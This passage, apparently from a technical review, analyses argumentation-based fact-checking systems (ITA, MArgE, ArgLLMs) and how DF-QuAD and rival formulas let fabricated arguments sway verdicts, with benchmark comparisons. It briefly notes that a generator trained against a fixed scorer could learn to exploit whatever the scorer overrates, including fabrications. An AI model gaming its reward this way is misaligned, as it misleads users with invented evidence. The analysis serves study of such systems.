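The most ambitious alternative is inference-time argumentation (ITA), in which Freedman and colleagues (2026) train a model to score arguments instead of prompting an existing one. The trees have a depth of one, with any number of arguments for and against the root claim, which always has a neutral prior. A final strength of one third or less means "false", two thirds or more means "true", and anything in between means "uncertain".

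The scorer is Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B with a small neural network attached. It reads the claim, the argument, and whether the argument supports or attacks the claim. The added network then converts the model's internal representation of this text into a number between 0 and 1, so the model never has to express its confidence in words or digits. Training has two stages:

1. In *priming*, only the added network learns. It learns to reproduce the scores that Qwen3-8B gives when prompted in the usual way.
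2. In *verdict training*, the scorer rates all the arguments about a claim whose correct verdict is known, and DF-QuAD computes the final strength. The target is 1 for a true claim, 0.5 for an uncertain one and 0 for a false one. The training algorithm calculates how much each base score contributed to the squared error, and adjusts both the added network and Qwen3-8B to reduce it.

The second stage works because DF-QuAD is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in any base score would affect the result. In the bat tree without its last line, the attacking fruit-bat argument scores 0.8 and the survey 0.9, so the claim's final strength is 0.55. The target is 0 because the claim is false. Raising the survey's score by 0.01 would raise the final strength by 0.005, and raising the fruit-bat argument's score by 0.01 would lower it by the same amount. Training therefore pushes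 the survey's score down and the fruit-bat argument's score up equally.

This method is attractive because nobody has to label the arguments. Freedman and colleagues needed only 1,000 claims with known verdicts, and took the true and false ones from TruthfulClaim and the uncertain ones from another dataset. The most accurate scorer learned from arguments that GPT-5 wrote for about half of these claims.

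They tested the scorers on 750 other claims, split evenly among true, false and uncertain, and on 1,746 real-world claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. Most of the AVeriTeC claims are false, so the reported measure is balanced accuracy, which gives each of the three verdicts equal weight. Every scorer rated the same arguments, written by an untrained Qwen3-8B.

| Source of the scores | Three-way test (accuracy) | AVeriTeC (balanced accuracy) | Ranking by quality |
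|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 | – |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.406 | 0.878 |
| Trained on verdicts | 0.677 | 0.460 | 0.709 |
| Trained on verdicts, ranking and consistency | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.921 |

Comparing the first two rows shows little benefit from prompted scores. When every argument gets 0.5, the verdict depends only on how many arguments there are on each side. Having Qwen3-8B rate its own arguments improved on these uniform scores by 3 percentage points in the three-way test and by almost nothing on AVeriTeC.

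Verdict training did much better, and the gain came from the second stage, since a scorer with priming alone reached only 0.588 and 0.410. In the three-way test, the trained scorer also beat Qwen3-8B answering directly (0.635), but its small lead over a version fine-tuned to answer directly (0.659) could be due to chance. On AVeriTeC, the best direct method scored 0.485, higher than the trained scorer.

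The improvement may not carry over to other models. Freedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-4-E4B. The recipe that had worked best for Qwen gave 0.491 in the three-way test and 0.370 on AVeriTeC, compared with 0.492 and 0.364 for prompted scores. Training on Gemma's own arguments worked better, at 0.517 and 0.404, but Gemma was still more accurate when it answered directly, at 0.524 and 0.444.

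### What did the trained scorer learn?

The last column of the table comes from a separate test. GPT-5 wrote sets of four arguments on the same side of a claim, in descending order of quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted shuffled versions of each set twice, and Freedman and colleagues removed arguments that it did not put in the intended order both times. They measured how closely each scorer's ranking matched this order, where 1 is a perfect match. The prompted scorer reached 0.878. The scorer trained on verdicts, which had produced the most accurate verdicts in the three-way test, reached only 0.709.

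One possible explanation is that the scorer had learned to judge whether the claim is true, not whether the argument is sound. Freedman and colleagues don't draw this inference, but the training method makes it plausible. How much training raises or lowers a score depends on the correct verdict, the argument's side and the other scores in the tree. If the irrelevant argument about powered flight replaced the one about fruit bats and had the same score, training would raise that score just as much. A scorer could reduce its error by estimating whether the claim is true, then giving high scores to one side and low scores to the other. Training would do little to make it distinguish between four arguments on the same side.

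The three-way test takes its true and false claims from StrategyClaim and its uncertain ones from a collection of controversial topics. A scorer could therefore do well on the uncertain claims by recognising a controversial topic and balancing the two sides, without assessing any of the arguments. All the AVeriTeC claims come from one source, and the gain over prompting was smaller there (5.4 points, compared with 9.2).

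However, poor ranking and accurate verdicts don't reliably go together. A scorer trained on verdicts with Qwen's own arguments ranked even worse, at 0.525, yet its accuracy in the three-way test was only 0.588. Freedman and colleagues also trained scorers with two extra goals, ranking arguments in the right order and giving paraphrases similar scores. With DF-QuAD, these goals improved the ranking to 0.921 but cut accuracy in the three-way test to 0.584. With another formula in place of DF-QuAD, the same goals gave an accuracy of 0.680. This suggests that a scorer might do both well, though the researchers don't report how well that version ranked arguments. They also think that noise in the artificial training data may partly explain the worse ranking. And 0.709 is still a fairly good match, so that scorer still responded to quality to some extent.

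A more direct test would use true claims with fabricated arguments in their favour. Suppose the root claim is that bats can see, and a generator supports it with an invented survey that found working retinas in all forty species. A scorer that judges arguments should give the survey a low score, while one that judges claims would give it a high score because it supports a true claim. The verdict would be correct either way, but the second scorer would present a fabrication to the user as a strong reason for it. Freedman and colleagues report no such test.

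### Training the generator as well

Freedman and colleagues also trained the generator using reinforcement learning, which gives a model a numerical reward for each attempt at a task. The generator writes two sets of arguments about a claim, a scorer that stays unchanged during training rates them, and DF-QuAD computes a final strength for each set. A correct verdict earns 100 points. The reward falls towards −100 as the final strength moves further from the correct range, and output that the software can't read as arguments loses 1,000 points.

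Training the generator helped much less than training the scorer. With prompted scores, accuracy rose from 0.585 to 0.591 in the three-way test and from 0.406 to 0.426 on AVeriTeC. With the best trained scorer, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.677 to 0.668 and from 0.460 to 0.458. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it fell because the scorer had learned from arguments unlike those the trained generator writes.

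The reward doesn't penalise fabrication. An invented survey that supports the correct side gets the same reward as a real one if the scorer rates them equally highly, and training against a fixed scorer gives the generator many chances to exploit whatever that scorer overrates. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the arguments may be plausible but factually unsupported. They don't report whether training made fabrications more common, and the accuracy figures would not show this, because a fabrication that supports the correct side makes a correct verdict more likely.

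## How does a low score reduce a fabricated argument's influence?

DF-QuAD turns base scores into a verdict in two steps, which it repeats for every statement in the tree. Antonio Rago and three colleagues published it in 2016 as the "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate" algorithm. The calculation begins in the bottom layer, where arguments have no supporters or attackers and so keep their base scores as final strengths. For each statement above them, it does the following:

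1. Combine the final strengths of the supporters into one number, *S*, and those of the attackers into another, *A*. If the supporters have strengths *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, then *S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₙ). The formula for *A* is the same, and a side with no arguments counts as 0.
2. Move the statement's base score, *b*, towards 1 or 0. If *S* is at least as large as *A*, the final strength is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*). Otherwise it is *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*).

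The formula in step 1 also gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. Adding an argument never weakens its side, but each one adds less than it would alone, and the total can't exceed 1. The formula treats the arguments as independent even when they aren't. If three generators repeat the same misconception and each version scores 0.80, together they count for 0.992.

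In step 2, the base score covers a fraction of the remaining distance, and that fraction equals the gap between the two sides. If the supporters lead by 0.4, a claim at 0.5 moves 40% of the way to 1, reaching 0.7.

### Two fabrications against one sound argument

Suppose the root claim is again that bats are blind, with a neutral prior of 0.5. The argument about fruit bats attacks the claim and has a score of 0.80. Two fabrications support the claim, the 1974 survey and a laboratory test that every bat failed.

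If the evaluator fails to detect both fabrications and scores each at 0.80, *S* is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and *A* is 0.80. The claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58, so the system answers "true". If the evaluator scores each fabrication at the minimum, 0.05, *S* is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975 and *A* is still 0.80. The claim ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.7025, or about 0.15, so the system answers "false".

The evaluator doesn't have to score the fabrications that low to keep the answer "false". At 0.50 each ("moderately certain" in MArgE), the two combine to 0.75 and the claim ends at 0.475. At 0.65 each ("quite certain"), they combine to 0.88, which is enough to outweigh the argument about fruit bats.

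The evaluator has to catch both fabrications, however, because missing one can undo most of the benefit of catching the other. If it gives the survey 0.05 but leaves the laboratory test at 0.80, *S* is 0.81 and the claim ends at 0.505, which is still "true". With a neutral prior, reducing one argument's strength moves the root claim by half the reduction, multiplied by (1 − strength) for every other argument on the same side. Marking down the survey moves the claim by 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.075. Marking down the laboratory test afterwards moves it by 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.356, almost five times as far.

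Rating the root claim can also protect the verdict. If the evaluator had rated the claim "probably false", or 0.25, the two fabrications would have raised that rating only to 0.37 despite their scores of 0.80, and the verdict would have been right.

### When a low score isn't enough

The following cases are hypothetical calculations, not experimental results. They use MArgE's label values and limits on the number of arguments to show what DF-QuAD would compute if argument trees like these arose.

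Arguments with low scores can still decide the verdict if nothing opposes them. A single supporting argument at 0.05, the evaluator's lowest label, raises the claim to 0.525, which is enough for MArgE to return "true". Three generators can write at most nine arguments in a tree of depth one, and if all nine support the claim at 0.05, they combine to 0.37 and raise it to 0.68. The three-verdict system that Freedman and colleagues built in 2026 requires a final strength of two thirds for "true", so it would return "uncertain" for one such argument but "true" for eight.

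An opposing argument with a decent score largely offsets the combined influence of many low-scoring arguments. It would take 32 supporters scored 0.05 to outweigh one attacker scored 0.80. The risk is greatest when the generators all take the same side, which MArgE allows.

A more serious problem is that a fabrication can regain its strength in deeper trees. Suppose the evaluator gives the survey 0.05, but the generator has also written a supporting argument: "Most bats hunt by echolocation, not by sight." This is true and sounds relevant, so the evaluator gives it 0.80. With nothing attacking the survey, its final strength is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.81, slightly more than if the evaluator had scored it as credible and it had no supporters. If the same thing happens to both fabrications, the root claim's strength returns to 0.58.

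Extending the scale down to 0 would barely help, because the survey would still end at 0.80. DF-QuAD uses a base score as a starting point, so a low score means that an argument is weak unless something supports it. The score can't mark a statement as false regardless of its support. In an ArgLLM, the survey would have one supporter and one attacker, and would stay at 0.05 if they were equally strong. In MArgE, it can have three supporters and no attackers, and three supporters at 0.80 each would raise it to 0.99, higher than the best label the evaluator can give.

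Differences in score matter less when both sides have several good arguments. A neutral claim with one supporter at 0.80 and one attacker at 0.65 ends at 0.575. With three of each at the same scores, the supporters combine to 0.992 and the attackers to 0.957, so the claim ends at only about 0.52. If the attackers are fabrications that the evaluator scored lower but did not reject, the lower scores have almost no effect. Raising one attacker from "quite certain" to "certain" would change the verdict to "false".

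### What the monotonicity result guarantees

Freedman and colleagues call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the root claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The survey is pro because it supports the claim that bats are blind. An attack on the survey is con, and an attack on that attack is pro. They proved that under DF-QuAD, lowering a pro argument's score never strengthens the root claim, and lowering a con argument's score never weakens it.

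They prove that raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the root claim's final strength, and raising the base score of a con argument never increases it. So lowering a fabricated pro argument's score never strengthens the claim. The proof follows the path from the argument up to the root claim. If a statement gets stronger, anything it supports gets stronger or stays the same, and anything it attacks gets weaker or stays the same. Each attack on the path reverses the direction of the change, so an even number of attacks restores the original direction.

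The same holds for adding arguments, because adding an argument with nothing beneath it has the same effect as raising its score from 0. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a user who changes the verdict from "false" to "true" by adding a supporting argument.

Lowering a fabricated supporter's score can have no effect. If another supporter has a strength of 1, *S* is 1 whatever the others score. This can happen in an ArgLLM, where the model can give an argument 100%. In MArgE the top label is worth 0.95, so a base score alone can't give a supporter a strength of 1.

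Lowering a fabricated argument's score weakens its effect on the root claim, but this can make the verdict less accurate. Suppose the root claim is that bats can see, which is true. An invented survey that found working retinas in forty species supports the claim with a score of 0.80, and an argument about echolocation attacks it with 0.65. The claim ends at 0.575, and the system correctly returns "true". If the evaluator instead correctly gives the invented survey a score of 0.05, the claim falls to 0.20 and the system wrongly returns "false".

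Something similar can happen further down the tree. Suppose the generator invents the 1974 survey and then invents a retraction that attacks it. If both score 0.80, the retraction lowers the survey's final strength to 0.16. If the evaluator catches only the invented retraction and gives it 0.05, the survey's final strength rises to 0.76. With no other arguments in the tree, this raises the strength of the claim that bats are blind from 0.58 to 0.88.

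The monotonicity result can't rule out such cases, because it applies to any change in score, justified or not. The reason to mark down fabrications is that the remaining arguments should be a better guide on average, but only experiments can establish whether they are.

### Would another formula do better?

DF-QuAD is one of several rules of this kind, and the web tool described in *ArgLLM-App* (2026) can use others. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) divides such rules into an aggregation function, which combines the supporters and attackers, and an influence function, which applies the result to the base score. DF-QuAD's aggregation function uses multiplication, and its influence function is linear.

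In QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, an evaluator could not neutralise a fabrication even by scoring it 0. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), which uses QuAD, gives the formula. If a statement has both supporters and attackers, QuAD calculates one result from the attackers and another from the supporters, and averages them. If it has only attackers, QuAD uses the attackers' result alone. A neutral claim with one attacker at 0.80 therefore ends at 0.10. Adding a supporter with a strength of 0 brings in a second result of 0.5, and the average is 0.30, which triples the claim's strength. DF-QuAD removes this jump, which is the "discontinuity" in its name.

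The *quadratic energy model*, which Nico Potyka published in 2018, adds strengths instead of multiplying them. The "energy" *E* of a statement is the sum of its supporters' strengths minus the sum of its attackers' strengths. The final strength is *b* + (1 − *b*) × *h*(*E*) if *E* is positive and *b* − *b* × *h*(−*E*) if *E* is negative, where *h*(*x*) = *x*² / (1 + *x*²).

In the example with two fabrications, scores of 0.80 give an energy of 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. Since *h*(0.8) is 0.39, the claim ends at 0.70. Scores of 0.05 give an energy of −0.7, and the claim ends at 0.34. Both verdicts are the same as with DF-QuAD, but the verdicts differ when the fabrications are scored "moderately certain" (0.50). Their scores then add up to 1.0, more than the attacker's 0.80, so the claim ends at 0.52 and the answer is "true".

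A third option is a logistic rule. *PeerArg* (Sukpanichnant, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) used it alongside DF-QuAD to predict from a paper's reviews whether a conference or journal would accept the paper. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The rule applies the inverse of this function to the base score, which puts it on an unlimited scale. It then adds the supporters' strengths, subtracts the attackers' strengths, and converts the result back. A base score of 0.05 becomes −2.94, so one supporter with a strength of 0.80 raises it only to −2.14, which converts back to 0.10.

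The table compares calculated results for the three rules. The first three columns of results are for the claim with two fabricated supporters and one sound attacker. The fourth is for a neutral claim with nine supporters at 0.05 and no attackers. The last is for an argument marked down to 0.05 that has one supporter at 0.80.

| Rule | Fabrications at 0.80 | Fabrications at 0.05 | Fabrications removed | Nine at 0.05 | Marked down, then supported |
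|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Logistic rule | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

DF-QuAD is clearly the worst on the last measure. The other two rules make it much harder for a marked-down argument to recover. They also preserve more of the difference between the two sides when both are strong. With three supporters at 0.80 against three attackers at 0.65, the quadratic energy model puts a neutral claim at 0.58, compared with 0.52 for DF-QuAD. But both rules sum the arguments' scores with no upper limit, so it takes fewer weak arguments to outweigh a good one. Seventeen supporters at 0.05 outweigh an attacker at 0.80 under either rule, about half as many as DF-QuAD requires.

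Freedman and colleagues show that the quadratic energy model also satisfies a strict version of the monotonicity result. As long as no base score is exactly 0 or 1, lowering an argument's score always changes the root claim's final strength, even if only slightly.

### DF-QuAD and quadratic energy in experiments

Ng and colleagues ran MArgE with both rules on TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim. The figures are the share of correct verdicts.

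| Test set | Root claim | Depth | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | neutral | 1 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| TruthfulClaim | neutral | 2 | 0.690 | 0.676 |
| TruthfulClaim | rated | 1 | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| TruthfulClaim | rated | 2 | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| StrategyClaim | neutral | 1 | 0.660 | 0.656 |
| StrategyClaim | neutral | 2 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| StrategyClaim | rated | 1 | 0.796 | 0.768 |
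| StrategyClaim | rated | 2 | 0.824 | 0.766 |

With a neutral prior, the rules perform almost equally. When GPT-4o-mini also rates the root claim, DF-QuAD is ahead by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Ng and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but the formulas suggest a reason. Suppose GPT-4o-mini rates a claim "probably false" (0.25), and the small models write six supporters and three attackers, all with a score of 0.80. Under DF-QuAD, each side's combined strength is close to 1, so the two sides nearly cancel out and the claim only rises to 0.26. Under the quadratic energy model, the three extra supporters raise it to 0.89. DF-QuAD tends to preserve the root claim's rating when both sides are strong, which helps if GPT-4o-mini's own judgment is more reliable than the small models' arguments.

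If this explanation is right, DF-QuAD's advantage comes from cases in which the arguments, fabricated or not, hardly affect the verdict, and has little to do with how DF-QuAD handles fabrications.

Ng and colleagues say that their result agrees with earlier findings for ArgLLMs. Freedman and colleagues do describe the quadratic energy model as slightly worse than DF-QuAD, but their published figures don't really support this. With a neutral prior and one argument on each side, the two rules must give the same verdict, since the side with the higher score wins under both. In the 66 comparisons across models and test sets from Freedman and colleagues' other three settings, the quadratic energy model is ahead slightly more often than DF-QuAD, and nearly half are ties. Most of the differences are only one or two percentage points.

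There is less evidence on the logistic rule. Sukpanichnant and colleagues' best configuration for one set of conference reviews used it, but their best configuration overall used DF-QuAD. The configurations also differed in other ways, and the arguments were sentences from existing reviews, so the results don't show how either rule performs on arguments fabricated by a language model.

### A rule that keeps discredited arguments strong

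A small change to the logistic rule can defeat the purpose of giving an argument a low score. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a system for labelling industrial data, such as readings from a building's ventilation equipment. Language models write arguments for and against each candidate label, and a human reviewer, called the steward, can reject, change or add arguments before the system stores a decision.

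Their rule calculates the strength of an argument as the logistic function of *b* + 0.3 × (sum of supporters) − 0.3 × (sum of attackers). Arguments on the same side support each other and attack those on the other side, so the system repeats the calculation, ten times by default, until the numbers settle. A candidate's margin is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of those against it, and the candidate with the highest margin wins.

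Unlike the rule in *PeerArg*, this rule puts the base score into the logistic function without first applying the inverse. An argument with no supporting or attacking arguments therefore ends with a strength of 0.50 if its base score is 0, and only 0.73 if its base score is 1. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge this, and note that adding or removing an argument can matter more than a modest change in its score.

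If the two fabrications about bats both have a base score of 0.80, the rule gives the claim a margin of 0.80. Lowering both scores to 0.05 reduces the margin only to 0.39, so the fabrications still outweigh the sound argument about fruit bats. Removing them reduces the margin to −0.69.

Akhtar and Freeman use an invented warranty case about an air-handling unit, where the possible causes of the fault are a faulty sensor and a loose damper linkage. One argument for the sensor cites a service bulletin that covers only units with other serial numbers. They say the steward should remove this argument because it is an error, not "an applicable argument that merely deserves a lower score".

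In their calculation, the steward rejects the bulletin and adds a new argument against the sensor. The sensor's margin falls from 0.907 to −1.016, and the linkage wins with 0.839. Under their formula, with no other changes, lowering the bulletin argument's base score from 0.80 to 0.05 would reduce the sensor's margin to about 0.66, while removing the argument would reduce it to about −0.04. Either change would have been enough for the linkage to win here, but removal reduces the margin about four times as much.

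Akhtar and Freeman use the rule because the software they build on already included it, and they don't claim it is better than the alternatives. They chose the weight of 0.3 and the base scores for illustration, and recommend comparing the rule with DF-QuAD on cases with known answers. Until someone does, the main lesson is that the formula limits how much effect a low base score has.

### Lower the score or remove the argument?

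With DF-QuAD, removing an argument that has no supporting or attacking arguments of its own has nearly the same effect as giving it a low score, because removal is equivalent to a score of 0. In the example with two fabrications, the claim's final score is 0.15 if they score 0.05 and 0.10 if the system removes them.

The difference is much larger when the argument has supporters. Removing the survey and everything beneath it prevents true statements about echolocation from raising it back to 0.81. This doesn't harm the rest of the tree, because the arguments beneath the survey affect the root claim only through it. Removal also stops low scores from adding up.

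The disadvantage is that the evaluator's mistakes become final. Suppose it has never come across the recordings from bat retinas and gives the true argument about them a score of 0.05. If the argument has a good supporter, such as a description of how researchers made the recordings, DF-QuAD can raise its strength to 0.81. A supporter can raise a fabricated argument's strength in the same way, and the formula can't distinguish between the two cases. The problem would be particularly acute in MArgE, because its lowest label covers both false and unfamiliar arguments. One compromise would let attackers weaken a low-scored argument further but prevent supporters from strengthening it, though this would also stop true arguments from recovering.

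Removing arguments also requires a cut-off. With soft weighting, an argument that scores 0.21 has almost the same influence as one that scores 0.19, but a cut-off at 0.20 keeps the first and removes the second. Small inconsistencies in the evaluator's scores can then decide the verdict, which is one reason to choose the cut-off by a method with a statistical guarantee instead of by hand.

If the system removes every argument, a neutral root claim stays at exactly 0.5. MArgE would then return "true" and an ArgLLM "false", with no argument to justify either answer. A system that deletes arguments therefore needs a third verdict for claims left with no credible arguments.

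## Does scoring the arguments improve the verdict?

Ng and colleagues tested MArgE on the 500 claims from each of TruthfulClaim, StrategyClaim and MedClaim, and averaged its accuracy over three runs. They compared it with several simpler methods:

- each of the three small models judging the claim alone
- a majority vote of the three small models
- a majority vote of three separate argument trees, one from each small model, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the arguments as it does in MArgE
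- GPT-4o-mini judging the claim alone
- a debate between two small models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Ng and colleagues tested the models that judged claims alone, and the small models' majority vote, with both a plain true-or-false question and a prompt to reason step by step. They reported whichever was more accurate. For GPT-4o-mini, this was step-by-step reasoning on all three test sets.

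| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best small model alone | 0.710 | 0.652 | 0.602 |
| Majority vote of the small models | 0.724 | 0.642 | 0.570 |
| MArgE, ratings for arguments only, depth 1 | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.580 |
| MArgE, ratings for arguments only, depth 2 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.574 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.760 |
| MArgE, ratings for arguments and root claim, depth 1 | 0.837 | 0.797 | 0.715 |
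| MArgE, ratings for arguments and root claim, depth 2 | 0.837 | 0.804 | 0.733 |

When GPT-4o-mini rates only the arguments, MArgE is not much more accurate than the small models that wrote them. At depth one, it is more accurate than their majority vote by 5.3 percentage points on StrategyClaim and 1.0 on MedClaim, but less accurate by 0.9 on TruthfulClaim. It is 9 to 18 points less accurate than GPT-4o-mini alone, so most of the evaluator's knowledge about these claims does not affect the verdict.

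An evaluator that only rates arguments can reject bad ones but can't add good ones. If all three small models argue only that bats are blind, a root claim that starts neutral still ends above 0.5, even when the evaluator gives every argument the lowest label.

### Rating the root claim

Accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons (three test sets, two depths and two ways of merging the trees) when GPT-4o-mini also rated the root claim. The gains ranged from 10.2 to 15.9 points and averaged 13.3. No other change that Ng and colleagues tested in their main ablation had an average effect of much more than one point. Merging similar arguments instead of keeping them all lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Adding a second layer of arguments lowered it by 1.2 points when the root claim had a neutral prior and raised it by 0.9 when the root claim had a rating.

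The root claim's rating matters so much because of how DF-QuAD calculates the final strength. If GPT-4o-mini labels the claim "true", its base score is 0.95. When the attackers' combined strength exceeds the supporters' by a gap *d*, the final strength is 0.95 × (1 − *d*). This is below 0.5 only if *d* is greater than 1 − 0.5/0.95, or about 0.47. Overturning a claim labelled "probably true" (0.75) takes a gap of more than 0.33. Supporters need the same leads to overturn "false" and "probably false". With a neutral prior, any lead decides the verdict.

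This is why a low rating for the root claim kept the verdict correct in the bat example, even though both fabrications scored 0.80. High accuracy with a rated root claim therefore doesn't show that the evaluator catches fabrications.

The rating offers less protection when all the arguments are on one side. A single unopposed supporting argument labelled "moderately certain" (0.50) raises the claim's score from 0.05 to 0.525, which is enough to overturn "false".

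### Do the arguments add anything to that rating?

With a rated root claim, MArgE beats GPT-4o-mini alone by 3.5 points on TruthfulClaim and by 1.0 on StrategyClaim. Some of this difference could come from the change of prompt rather than the arguments, because GPT-4o-mini chooses between "true" and "false" when it works alone, and from five labels when it rates the root claim for MArgE. Using the five-label rating by itself as the verdict would be a better control, but Ng and colleagues don't report that result. They also don't report how often the arguments overturned the rating.

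Freedman and colleagues did include such a control in their ArgLLM experiments. They asked each model for its confidence in the claim as a percentage and counted anything above 50% as "true". The same question supplies the root claim's base score in the full system, so the difference between the two results shows what the arguments contribute. These are the figures for OpenAI's models with trees of depth one:

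| Model and test set | True-or-false question | Confidence only | Arguments, neutral prior | Arguments, rated root claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, TruthfulClaim | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, StrategyClaim | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MedClaim | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the arguments raised accuracy by two points on TruthfulClaim and did not change it on the other two sets. Across all 22 combinations of model and test set, adding one layer of arguments raised accuracy in ten, lowered it in six and made no difference in six. The average change was a gain of 0.3 points with one layer and a loss of 0.4 points with two. The largest gain was four points, for Mixtral on TruthfulClaim.

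These models scored their own arguments, so the figures don't rule out a larger benefit from an external evaluator. They show that a system can look accurate even when its arguments contribute almost nothing to its verdicts.

GPT-4o answered 85% of the medical claims correctly when asked directly, but 74% when the verdict depended on its own arguments and its own scores for them. Weak generators can't explain this drop, since GPT-4o is a larger model than GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-4o also rated the root claim, accuracy rose to 83%. With one argument on each side and a neutral prior, the higher-scoring argument decides the verdict, and a model that answers correctly when asked directly can still write a better-sounding argument for the wrong side. Freedman and colleagues suggest that without special training, even powerful models may be limited in how well they generate and score arguments.

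### What the experiment doesn't isolate

MArgE's distinctive feature is its external evaluator, but no run replaces the evaluator with self-scoring while keeping everything else the same. Ng and colleagues compare MArgE with published ArgLLM results. On TruthfulClaim, for instance, MArgE gets 84% with a rated root claim, and an ArgLLM using Mistral gets 76%. But the two systems also differ in their prompts, number of generators, number of arguments and rating scale, so the eight-point difference can't be credited to the evaluator. The closest evidence is from Wadhwa and colleagues, who found an average gain of 6.6 points when they replaced self-scores with a larger model's scores.

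The experiment is more informative about merging. The vote between three separate trees uses the same generation prompts and the same evaluator as MArgE, so the main difference is whether the arguments are merged into one tree. MArgE was more accurate in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.4 points. One likely reason is that a vote ignores margins, so a tree that ends at 0.51 counts as much as one that ends at 0.95. Another is that a sound argument from Llama can offset a fabrication from Phi only if both are in the same tree.

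Ng and colleagues tried to strengthen this effect by having Llama look for further support and attack relations within the merged tree, which could let one model's argument directly attack another model's fabrication. Across eight configurations, accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points and fell by 0.9 on average.

MArgE always reports the accuracy of whichever of its two merging methods did better, which would normally be a reason to discount the figure a little. In the main results this makes no difference, because keeping all the arguments was at least as accurate as merging similar ones in every configuration, so choosing that method in advance would have given the same numbers.

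Chance is a bigger concern. For a system that is right about 80% of the time, a test on 500 claims has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. The three runs don't reduce this margin, because they use the same claims. They measure the effect of the models' random variation, which is small, with a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points.

MArgE's lead over GPT-4o-mini alone amounts to about 17 claims on TruthfulClaim and 5 on StrategyClaim. Both methods judged the same claims, so a paired test could detect smaller differences than the margin of error suggests, but it needs the number of claims they disagreed on, which isn't published. The 1-point lead on StrategyClaim could easily be chance, while the 13-point effect of rating the root claim is far too large and consistent for that.

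### Why the arguments hurt on MedClaim

On MedClaim, GPT-4o-mini was right 76.0% of the time alone, but only 71.5% in MArgE with one layer of arguments and 73.3% with two. MArgE's calculation included GPT-4o-mini's own rating of the claim, so the small models' arguments most likely turned some correct ratings into wrong verdicts.

Ng and colleagues think the likely cause is that the arguments contain specialised knowledge but come from models that don't specialise in medicine. The models' own results support this, since they got only 55.4% to 60.2% of the medical claims right, when guessing would get about 50%. Models with accuracy this low will often generate arguments for the wrong side.

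The evaluator is supposed to limit the effect of bad arguments by giving them low scores. If it had done so reliably, the loss should have been small, since overturning a "true" or "false" rating takes a lead of 0.47. The vote between separate trees did even worse, at 66.9% with two layers. Each of those trees contained only one model's arguments, so another model's argument was less likely to counter a mistake.

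MedClaim is therefore the clearest case where the user would have done better to ignore the arguments and ask the evaluator directly for a verdict. In general, arguments from weaker models can improve on a stronger model's judgment only if they contain facts or considerations it would otherwise have missed, and if it can distinguish the reliable arguments from the unreliable ones.

### Is it better than a debate?

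The main baseline is a debate method that Khan and colleagues published in 2024. Two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third reads the transcript and decides. Ng and colleagues used each pair of their small models as debaters and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To make the comparison fair, they ran MArgE with the same two models as generators and had GPT-4o-mini rate the root claim. With trees of depth one, MArgE beat every debate arrangement in six of nine combinations of model pair and test set.

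Debate results depended heavily on which model had which role. With Llama and Phi on TruthfulClaim, the judge was right 84.2% of the time when Phi opened the debate and Llama defended the correct answer, but only 59.4% of the time when Phi did both.

This makes MArgE's advantage larger than the count of six out of nine suggests. Someone checking a claim doesn't know which answer is correct, so they can't assign the more persuasive model to defend it. Averaging over the four role arrangements gives a better idea of what to expect in practice:

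| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, average over pairs and roles | 0.740 | 0.689 | 0.607 |
| MArgE, average over pairs, depth 1 | 0.819 | 0.786 | 0.691 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.760 |

On average, GPT-4o-mini was less accurate after reading a debate between small models than on its own. In MArgE, GPT-4o-mini rates the root claim without seeing any arguments, so a persuasive fabrication can't influence that rating. The arguments can still change the verdict, but only if one side outweighs the other by enough under DF-QuAD.

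In MArgE at depth one, GPT-4o-mini reads about eight times as many tokens per claim as when judging a debate (roughly 4,000 compared with 500), but writes fewer than half as many. The small models read about a third as many tokens as in a debate and write about two thirds as many.

Ng and colleagues say that rating several arguments in one prompt would make MArgE cheaper than debate at depth one. It would use fewer tokens in total, but even after the 70% saving they estimate, GPT-4o-mini would read about 1,200 tokens per claim. That is more than twice as many as in a debate, and those are the tokens OpenAI charges for. A second layer of arguments more than triples what GPT-4o-mini reads, for a gain of about one point. Asking GPT-4o-mini directly about the claim takes one short prompt and no other models.

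### A verdict that people can inspect

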